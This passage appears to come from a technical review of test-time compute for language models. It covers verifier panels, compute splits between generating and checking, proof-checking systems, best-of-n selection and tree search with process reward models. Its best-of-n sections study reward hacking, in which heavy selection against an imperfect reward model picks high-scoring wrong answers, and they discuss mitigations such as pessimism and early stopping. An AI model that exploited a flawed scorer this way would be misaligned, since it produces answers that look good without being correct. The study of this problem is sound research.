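
On real data, extra judges sometimes wasted money but did little harm. On MATH-500, nine judges accepted 5.2% more wrong answers and 2.6% more correct ones than a single judge did, so the condition held overall. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average barely changed, and verified success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones than a single judge did, which raised verified success by 1.2 points with 4 answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

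### Splitting a budget between producing and checking

Written checks use computation that could have produced more answers. If a system writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, Singhi and colleagues put the total cost at

C = S(1 + λV)

The study's trained judge wrote checks about twice as long as the solutions (λ = 2), so generating one solution and checking it 32 times took as much computation as generating 65 unchecked solutions. Earlier studies had compared methods using the same number of solutions, which made checking look efficient. With 32 checks per solution, the judge needed a quarter as many solutions to match voting, but it used far more computation in total.

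Singhi and colleagues counted all the computation, including the checking, and found that voting worked better than checking when the compute budget was small but worse when it was large. In the table, a trained judge is a model fine-tuned to check solutions, and a prompted judge is the same model that wrote them.

| Model and judge | Benchmark | Computation to match voting's best | Gain over voting's best | Computation for that gain |
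|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority. On the hardest level of MATH, it beat voting by up to 30% in relative terms. Voting stops improving at around a hundred solutions, so it is the better choice when compute is limited, and any compute left after that point is better used for checking.

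Singhi and colleagues used the trained Llama judge on MATH to measure the best way to split a compute budget C between generating solutions and checking them, for budgets large enough to make checking worthwhile. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

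These exponents come from one generator and one kind of judge. Iyengar proposes that users measure their own systems instead. The user collects a few dozen answers to each question in a set with known solutions and records the judges' verdicts. A program called SPLIT then estimates how hard the questions are and how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. It uses these estimates to predict verified success for every plan within the budget and picks the best.

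Iyengar tested this on half of each benchmark after calibrating on the other half, counting a judge call as costing the same as an answer. The table shows how many points of verified success each rule lost compared with the best plan in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
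| Always nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |

SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change which one is best. In a test on MATH with a simulated verifier, its largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but its choices lost only 0.54 points. However, its calibration set for GPQA was half of the questions, or 323, and for a new subject an expert would have to answer every calibration question.

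Iyengar also examined using part of the budget for a second generator. If Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B had failed on MATH problems independently, mixing them would have added 5 points. The actual gain was 1.6 points, because both models tend to fail on the same problems.

### Searching long proofs for errors

A vote can't choose between two long proofs, and a judge can easily miss one false step in thirty pages. An expert has to read whatever the judge accepts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore set an asymmetric goal: the verifier may reject at most a small share of valid proofs, such as 5%, and should reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. If a share p of the proofs is valid, an expert has to read

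1 + (1 − p)f / (pτ)

proofs for each valid one found, where τ and f are again the shares of valid and invalid proofs that the verifier accepts. This is one divided by the precision of the accepted proofs.

A model can judge a whole proof many times and reject it if enough verdicts are negative. More verdicts give a better estimate of how likely the model is to reject that proof. But they don't help if the model is more likely to reject some valid proofs than some invalid ones. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, the benefit of extra verdicts levelled off.

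The OSVerify system separates finding possible errors in a proof from confirming them. It splits the proof in two, then splits each half again unless that half is already simple enough. A model lists possible errors in the whole proof and in each part, always with the full proof as context. A second step classifies each suspected error separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify repeats this classification 16 times for each suspected error and rejects the proof if enough of the verdicts on any one error are "serious".

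The open model gpt-oss-120b was much better at confirming a specific error than at judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested it on solutions to the research problems in First Proof, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 at telling valid proofs from invalid ones and 0.90 at telling real errors from mistaken suspicions. The next table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

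| Benchmark | Repeated verdicts on whole proofs | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If 2% of research proofs were valid, the untrained OSVerify would reduce the number of proofs an expert has to read per valid one from about 34 to about 23. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same valid proofs they used to measure the results, so a user who has to set a threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse. With a threshold that allowed no false rejections on Putnam100, the untrained system rejected no invalid proofs, while the trained one still rejected 85.8%.

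With stronger commercial models, OSVerify found mathematical mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 survived correction, so the system has to distinguish serious errors from repairable ones. Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, without a formal proof checker, to check candidate proofs from an AI problem solver. Together the two systems proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a part of number theory and geometry, and experts confirmed the proofs.

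### How many answers it takes to trust a scaling curve

*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) shows why it is risky to choose the number of attempts, as people often do, by picking the highest point or the start of a plateau on a curve of accuracy against attempts. With 64 points on a curve, one may look best by luck, and a separate error bar for each point does not account for someone picking that point after seeing the curve. A safe choice needs a band that contains the whole true curve with, say, 95% probability.

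Such a band requires many answers. Sampling 64 answers to each of 100 MMLU-Pro questions, or 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate of every point on the curve, but a standard design would need 192,000 answers to guarantee all 64 points to within about three percentage points. The differences people want to detect are often no larger than that. Across 185 sets of stored answers and scores, the median curve was within about three points of its best value by the tenth attempt.

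Sarkar and Baichoo reduced the computation needed by separating two kinds of variation. With 64 attempts per question, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is correct comes from some questions being easier than others. This part doesn't matter if every round of testing uses the same full list of questions. To measure the remaining variance, they drew two new sets of answers to each question and checked how often only one of the two selected answers was correct. If the selected answer is correct with probability q, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance for that question.

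Their method also stops testing each number of attempts once the band at that number is narrow enough. It certified the MMLU-Pro curve with 79,133 answers, about 41% of the standard design's total. On the stored data, it used 74% as many answers as the most efficient rival method with the same guarantee for curves of up to 64 attempts, and 53% as many for curves of up to 1,024.

If an expert has to mark the answers, the number of labels may matter more than the number of answers. For a curve of the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer, the expert needs to mark an answer only when it beats every earlier score for that question. When no scores tie, the kth answer has a 1/k probability of beating all earlier ones, so 64 answers need on average about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.7 labels. The same method can certify coverage and majority voting, but those curves need more labels because coverage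 requires one for every answer up to the first correct one, and voting requires one for each distinct answer.

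## Best-of-n selection, and why more samples can give worse answers

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n attempts. It can do worse with more attempts because each new attempt can replace the current choice, unlike in a system that accepts the first answer to pass a test. More attempts raise the winning score, but answers with the highest scores may be correct less often than answers with moderately high scores.

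Suppose the reward model misses a mistake in one attempt in a thousand and scores that attempt higher than any correct answer. The chance of getting at least one such attempt is 1% with 10 samples, 63% with 1,000, and more than 99% with 5,000. Best-of-n picks a wrong answer of this kind whenever there is one. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

### How far selection moves the output

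The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far best-of-n moves the output from what the model usually writes. If the model writes answer y with probability π(y) and best-of-n returns it with probability π_n(y), then

KL = Σ_y π_n(y) · log(π_n(y) / π(y))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If best-of-n made every answer it could return ten times as likely, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

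For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the reward model. To see why, replace each answer's score by its rank u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. The rank of a single attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest rank among n attempts has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 attempts must all rank below it. The divergence between these two distributions is

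∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 100 attempts this is about 3.6 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound, and gave conditions for equality. Ties between scores can make the true value smaller. If a model gives one of two answers, each half the time, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many attempts it makes.

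The divergence also limits how much the average score can rise. Mroueh showed that the rise is at most σ√(2·KL) if the scores of single attempts have standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The table compares this limit with the actual rise for normally distributed scores.

| Attempts | KL bound (nats) | Limit on the rise in score | Actual rise, normal scores |
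|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ |

Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts adds only about 1.3 standard deviations to the winning score, and some or all of that gain may be scoring error.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because they would have to judge a great many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then ran best-of-n with the small models and scored the chosen answers with the large one.

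The true score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If R is the gain in true score over a single attempt and d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best n is about 150, and best-of-n becomes no better than a single attempt at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions at up to 60,000 attempts. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did hardly better than chance.

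For true quality to fall as n grows, the errors must be especially large among the highest-scoring answers. Ordinary random error is not enough. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be 1.5 points better than average. Half of the apparent gain is false, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

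Later work explained the role of training data, for which the 2022 experiments had found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-weight model as the truth, smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, more selection brings no further gain and may do harm. Since K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n, more training data makes more attempts worthwhile. The proofs by Aouad and colleagues leave the exact rate open. Ignoring constants, the useful number of attempts grows somewhere between √M and M. The gain itself grows very slowly with data, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by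 only 41%.

### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) bases its account of over-optimisation on this comparison.

Among n attempts, about np are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong. Suppose the correct answers' scores are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and the wrong answers' scores with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of m normal draws lies at about μ + σ√(2 log m). For large n, we can ignore the difference between log n, log(np) and log(n(1 − p)), so the two highest scores are roughly

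μc + σc√(2 log n) for correct answers, and μw + σw√(2 log n) for wrong ones

The means matter most when n is small. As n grows, √(2 log n) grows without limit, so the group with the larger spread eventually has the higher maximum. Correct answers can therefore score higher on average and still lose, if the wrong answers' scores vary more. Setting the two expressions equal gives the turnover point

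n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, n* is exp(5.56), or about 260. n* is very sensitive to both gaps. If the mean gap stays at 1, a spread gap of 0.5 gives an n* of about 7, and a spread gap of 0.2 gives about 270,000.

The formula is only a rough guide, as Yano and colleagues acknowledge. Take μc = 1, σc = 1, μw = 0 and σw = 1.3, which have the gaps that give 260, and let half of all attempts be correct. Calculating the success rate directly from the two distributions gives these figures:

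| Attempts | Chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 260 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 43% |

Success peaks between 10 and 20 attempts and falls back to 50% only after more than 3,000. In Yano and colleagues' simulations, n* was close to the best number of attempts, but here it is more than ten times that number.

The same distributions limit how much best-of-n can help. A pass from a pass-or-fail verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f. Similarly, a winning score of s multiplies those odds by the density of correct answers at s divided by the density of wrong ones. In this example, that ratio peaks at 2.7, at a score of about 2.4, and is below 1 for scores above 4.6. If only a tenth of attempts were correct, best-of-n could therefore succeed at most 23% of the time.

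### Four patterns, and what real scores showed

Going from one attempt to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. If the scores are normally distributed, that means μc > μw. The spreads determine what happens at very large n, so there are four possible patterns.

Yano and colleagues looked for these conditions in real scores. They used six leading reward models to score the attempts that Brown and colleagues had released, up to 10,000 per problem. The data covered 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The last column gives the share of cases that met each condition.

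| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Predicted success as n grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises throughout | 18.1% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | 70.8% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises | 1.4% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls throughout | 9.7% |

Overall accuracy kept rising even though most cases met the condition for over-optimisation. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 attempts to 39.5% at 8,192, but accuracy on the problems classed as reward hacking fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

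One likely reason is that reaching the turnover point often takes more samples than anyone would draw. For example, a mean gap of 2 and a spread gap of 0.3 put n* in the billions. Another likely reason is that a large spread doesn't guarantee a high maximum. On GSM8K, with all six reward models, the wrong answers' scores had a longer lower tail than upper tail. Much of their extra spread came from very low-scoring answers, which best-of-n never picks. The 70.8% is therefore probably well above the share of problems on which a user would see a decline.

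Even when an imperfect reward model would eventually select a correct answer as n grows, this takes more samples than with a perfect verifier. With a perfect verifier, the chance of failing on a given problem falls exponentially with n, but it falls only roughly as a power of n when the reward model's scores are normally distributed.

### When best-of-n is as good as any method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close to ideal any selection method can get with an imperfect reward model. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the model's own answers. Let C measure how much more often an ideal method would return its answers than the model writes them. They also call C coverage, but it is different from pass@k. If the ideal method returns a random correct answer, C is 1/p, where p is the probability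 that a single sample is correct.

Up to constant factors, they showed that best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term falls as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the attempts. The second term rises because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare answer is large. If an answer with probability 1/n has its score inflated by δ, it adds only δ²/n to the mean squared error, so δ can be as large as ε√n. For example, a reward model with a root-mean-square error ε of 0.01 can give the maximum score to a worthless answer that turns up once in 10,000 attempts.

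No method can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C. When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n comes close to that limit if n is about (1/p)·log(1/ε). With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 46 attempts. But the right n depends on p, which differs between problems and which the user rarely knows. Best-of-n can do worse when quality comes in many grades and the ideal method would strongly favour a few rare answers. Even with the best n, its shortfall can then be about ε^(2/3), which is ten times ε when ε = 0.001.

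### Choosing less greedily

Several methods reduce over-optimisation by not always taking the top score. Soft best-of-n draws n attempts and picks attempt i, with score r_i, with probability

exp(r_i/t) / Σ_j exp(r_j/t)

This is the softmax rule that language models use for tokens, applied to whole answers. As the temperature t approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as t grows, it approaches a random choice. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for a fixed t, the results converge as n grows, and the gap to their limit shrinks as 1/n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) report in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the softer choice helps most when the reward model is poor.

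Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule, which they call pessimism. It gives an answer with score r the weight

max(0, (r − c)/β)

The user sets β, and the program chooses c so that the weights average 1. It then returns one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose four attempts score 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. Then c is 0.5 and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, so the program returns the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5% of the time.

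The difference between the rules is greatest for rare answers with inflated scores. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1 to a worthless answer that the language model writes once in 10,000 attempts, and a score near 0 to everything else. With 10,000 attempts, best-of-n returns the worthless answer 63% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for soft best-of-n with t = 0.2 and about 0.06% for the pessimistic rule with β = 0.2. The pessimistic rule returns it least often because its weights grow only linearly with the score. Huang and colleagues proved that this rule can reach the ε√C limit, and that for a fixed β its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

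In the experiments, pessimism helped mainly with weak reward models. With 8,192 attempts from the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, scored by the weakest reward model, best-of-n did 5.6% worse than a single answer, while pessimism did 0.9% better. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and pessimism 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the results for pessimism used the best β for each task.

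*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses between the soft and pessimistic rules separately for each prompt, based on the top √n scores. If high scores are rare, it uses something close to soft best-of-n, since a cautious rule would seldom return the few outstanding answers. If many answers score near the maximum, it moves towards pessimism. With up to 1,024 attempts, true quality under best-of-n and soft best-of-n tended to rise and then fall, while pessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than pessimism without the later decline. But it measures only how the scores are spread, not whether the top-scoring answers are correct. According to Yano and colleagues, whether those answers are correct determines whether more attempts help.

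### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop drawing attempts before quality falls. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labelled answers. After at least 32 attempts, the program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It stops if the other distribution has the larger spread and the number of attempts has reached the estimated n*.

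The assumption about the means held in 89% of cases in the paper's data. With the Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 attempts, the rule cut compute by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%. On the reward-hacking subset, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 15.7% reached with 32 attempts. A turnover estimate that is too high could explain some of this shortfall. In the worked example, the rule would stop at about 260 attempts, long after the peak, even with perfect estimates of the means and spreads.

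All these methods require some knowledge of the problem or the reward model:

| Method | What it must know or assume |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The right n for each problem, which depends on p and the reward model's error |
| Soft best-of-n | A temperature suited to the reward model's accuracy |
| Pessimism | A good β, which ideally depends on C and ε |
| Best-of-Tails | A temperature, a threshold between the two rules, and at least about 50 attempts to estimate the tail |
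| Early stopping | That correct answers score higher on average, and that the scores form two roughly normal groups |

A user with labelled problems can choose these settings by trial. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best setting for a selection method. Yano and colleagues point out that HedgeTune needs labelled validation data. It picks one setting for a whole dataset, but problems in the same dataset can need very different ones. With the Skywork model, the single n with the best overall accuracy would be at least 8,192, by which point accuracy on the reward-hacking subset had fallen by more than two-thirds.

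## Tree search over partial solutions

Best-of-n scores an attempt only after the model has finished it. If a solution goes wrong in its second line, the model still writes all the remaining lines before the program discards it. Tree search scores solutions while they are incomplete, drops the weak ones, and continues each promising one in several ways. The partial solutions form a tree, with the problem at the root and a branch for each way of continuing.

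### Why checking midway saves work

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Only one attempt in 2^10 = 1,024 gets all ten right, so the model has to write about 10,000 steps on average to produce one correct solution. With a perfect step checker, the model can redraw each step until it is right, which takes two draws per step on average, or about 20 steps in all. For a twenty-step solution, the model would have to write about 21 million steps without the checker and about 40 with it.

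Small errors in the checker compound in the same way. Suppose half of the proposed steps are right, and the checker accepts all of them but also accepts one in ten of the wrong steps. An accepted step is then right with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91, and all the steps in an accepted chain of ten are right only 39% of the time.

A reliable check of the finished solution fixes most of this problem, because the program can start again whenever the check fails. The program would need about 2.6 chains on average, or 47 steps. Even a step checker that accepts half of all wrong steps would reduce the total from 10,000 steps to about 770. Weak step scores can therefore be very useful when the final result is also checked, but without that check their errors end up in the answer.

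### Process reward models

For solutions in ordinary language, the step checker is usually a process reward model, which takes the problem and the solution so far as input and scores the latest step. An outcome reward model, such as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, is trained only on whether the final answer is right.

Step labels are expensive to collect by hand. According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on 800,000 human-labelled steps. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried those labels with Google's PaLM 2 and found that even best-of-n easily exploited the resulting reward model. They suspected a mismatch between PaLM 2's solutions and the labelled ones, which GPT-4 had written.

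Snell and colleagues labelled each step of a solution without human annotators. The model completes the solution several times from that step, and the label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If 4 of 16 completions are right, the step gets 0.25. This label measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point rather than whether the step is correct. A correct step towards a method that the model handles badly gets a low score, and a wrong step can get a high one if the model often corrects the mistake later.

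The labels used to train the scorer have a large effect on the search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several scorers that guide the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B. A scorer trained on both step and outcome information did best, beating one trained only on final answers by 4.9% on two mathematics benchmarks. The outcome-trained scorer was still competitive, but one trained on pseudo-labels (automatically guessed step labels) did much worse.

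### Beam search

Beam search moves a fixed number of partial solutions forward together. In the version that Snell and colleagues used, with N beams and a width of M, the program

1. has the model write N first steps
2. scores each one with the process reward model
3. keeps the N/M with the highest scores
4. has the model write M different next steps for each one it kept, which makes N partial solutions again

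The program repeats the last three operations until the solutions are complete or it has done 40 rounds. With N = 16 and M = 4, each round keeps four partial solutions and continues each in four ways. The program then chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the solutions' scores.

Beam search can't return to a partial solution after dropping it. A lookahead version writes k more steps before scoring each partial solution, to avoid dropping good ones, but this takes k + 1 times as much compute.

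### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and can go back to a branch that looked poor at first. It began in computer Go and later became a core part of AlphaGo. Each round has four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branches until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: the model writes one or more next steps there, and the program adds them to the tree.
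3. Simulation: the model finishes the solution from a new step, and a scorer rates the result.
4. Backpropagation: the program updates the average score and the visit count of every branch on the path back to the root.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, give the usual selection rule. At partial solution s, the program takes the next step a with the highest value of

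Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) estimates the reward from taking step a, usually as the average score of the solutions that went through it. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is how many of those visits continued with a. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours steps it has rarely tried.

Suppose the program has visited s 16 times. It took step A 12 times, with an average score of 0.6, and step B 4 times, with an average of 0.5. If c = 1, A gets 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08 and B gets 0.5 + 0.83 = 1.33, so the program chooses B. If c = 0.1, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.58, so it chooses A.

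### Comparisons with best-of-n

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 MATH problems, giving each method the same number of generated solutions, up to 256. Beam search was clearly better on small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead generally did worse than either on the same budget.

The results depended heavily on difficulty. Snell and colleagues had the model try each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five groups by success rate. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

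This is probably because the model already solves easy problems without guidance, so more search mostly finds steps that the scorer rates too highly (the same over-optimisation affects best-of-n). Some of the solutions the search found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare, and even imperfect guidance helps.

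Choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation (16 solutions instead of 64), not counting the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty. Snell and colleagues also found that extra computation at inference could let a model beat one about 14 times larger with the same total computation, but only on problems the smaller model sometimes solved.

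Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found no gain from search in a later test with a newer scorer. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, they ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its companion process reward model on 23 mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 beams | 71.9% |
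| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| Coverage with 8 attempts | 79.8% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. But the two tree searches generated considerably more tokens than best-of-8, so they would probably have done worse in a comparison at equal token counts. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree and stops at the first complete one, so it depends entirely on the step scores.

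Those scores were less reliable early in a solution, when beam search has to use them to choose which partial solutions to keep. Their correlation with whether the answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n can use the later scores instead. The study covers only one pair of generator and scorer, but any scorer that is less reliable early on would cause the same problem.

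Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculated how many candidates a noisy scorer can handle. Suppose one candidate step is right and the others are wrong, the right one is better by Δ, and every score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. As in best-of-n, luck alone lifts the highest of the n − 1 wrong scores by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This lift exceeds Δ once the number of candidates passes

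n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

If Δ equals σ, n̂ is 2.6, which leaves little room to search. If Δ is 2.33σ, n̂ is about 16. The formula is deliberately conservative, because beam search keeps several candidates and the right one doesn't have to rank first.

Dalal and colleagues then ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with widths from one to four. At width k, the search kept k partial solutions and generated k continuations of each. They compared a process reward model with perplexity, which measures how probable the text is under the model that generated it.

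| Model | One sample per step | Change at width 4, perplexity (points) | Change at width 4, process reward model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | −3.9 | +8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | about 0 | +3.4 |

Whether search helped or hurt depended only on the scorer. But the gains don't show that search beats best-of-n, because the widest search generated sixteen candidates per step and the baseline only one, and best-of-16 might have gained as much.

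The amount of computation also matters when a small model with search matches a large one. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, guided by a process reward model, was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. The larger model needs roughly eleven times as much arithmetic per token, so the small one saves computation only if its search uses fewer than about eleven times as many tokens, with the reward model's computation counted as extra tokens.

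### Less variety and longer waits

Beam search also reduces variety, even when its scores are not biased. If a beam writes 16 candidates per round and keeps 4 based on scores that are pure noise, two survivors of the same round share a parent one time in five. After ten more rounds, two survivors trace back to different first steps only 0.8^10 = 11% of the time. If the survivors share a wrong first step, every answer may be wrong, whereas best-of-16 samples the first step independently 16 times. Splitting the budget among several separate beams would preserve more first steps, but the search within each beam would be narrower.

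Monte Carlo tree search is less exposed to this, but it is slow. Each round uses the scores from earlier rounds, so the rounds have to run one after another, whereas a hundred independent attempts can run at once. In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that Monte Carlo tree search with 12 rounds used fewer tokens than beam search with 8 beams and was slightly more accurate. A minority of hard requests still took very long.

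Running several rounds at once is difficult because rounds that start together use the same scores and pick the same branch. Kim and colleagues therefore count unfinished rounds as visits, which makes a branch less likely to be picked while another round is exploring it.

Kim and colleagues also stop some searches early. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, none of which exceeds 1, so it cannot rise as the solution gets longer. A search can therefore stop once every open branch scores below the acceptance threshold. That happened on only about 5% of MATH-500 problems, so they relaxed the rule by ignoring branches whose first step scored badly. Together with a scheduler that gives the freed capacity to other searches, these changes cut the 99th-percentile waiting time by a factor of up to 2.83 without lowering accuracy. The relaxed rule depends on first-step scores, so it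 would need new testing with any scorer that is unreliable on first steps.

### Models that already backtrack

Reasoning models do some of this searching themselves in the long chain of thought they write before answering. They try an approach, detect a problem and backtrack. Most of the comparisons above used older models that write short solutions, so those results provide little evidence about whether an external search still helps reasoning models.

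*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search on six reasoning models, using AIME problems and difficult science questions. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply with more than two beams. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, it stayed flat or declined.

These beam searches kept the partial solutions to which the model assigned the highest probability. A very similar signal gave Dalal and colleagues no gain with ordinary models, so the signal may have caused the failure, rather than the length of the chains. The experiment is a good reason not to rank a reasoning model's partial chains by probability, but it doesn't show whether a good step scorer would help.

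Scoring these chains is harder, though. A chain that explores a dead end and then backs out contains harmless wrong steps, and a scorer that checks only for mistakes would discard it. Labeling each step by finishing the solution from there avoids this problem in principle, but finishing a long chain many times from each step takes a lot of compute.

In other tasks, even what counts as a step is unclear. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, note that smaller steps allow finer guidance but create more branches and require more computation, while larger steps give less precise feedback. They conclude that tree search works best when a program or an accurate scorer can verify the finished result, as in mathematics and programming. Half a program usually can't pass any tests, so searches over code often treat a whole function or program as one step. An essay or a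 business plan has neither natural steps nor a reliable final check, and it is hard to predict from a good opening paragraph whether the rest will work.

### Formal proof search

Proofs in Lean have clear steps and a dependable final check. Each step is a tactic, a short command that changes the list of known facts and remaining goals. Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately, but a valid tactic may not lead to a complete proof, so a search has to estimate which partial proofs are worth continuing.

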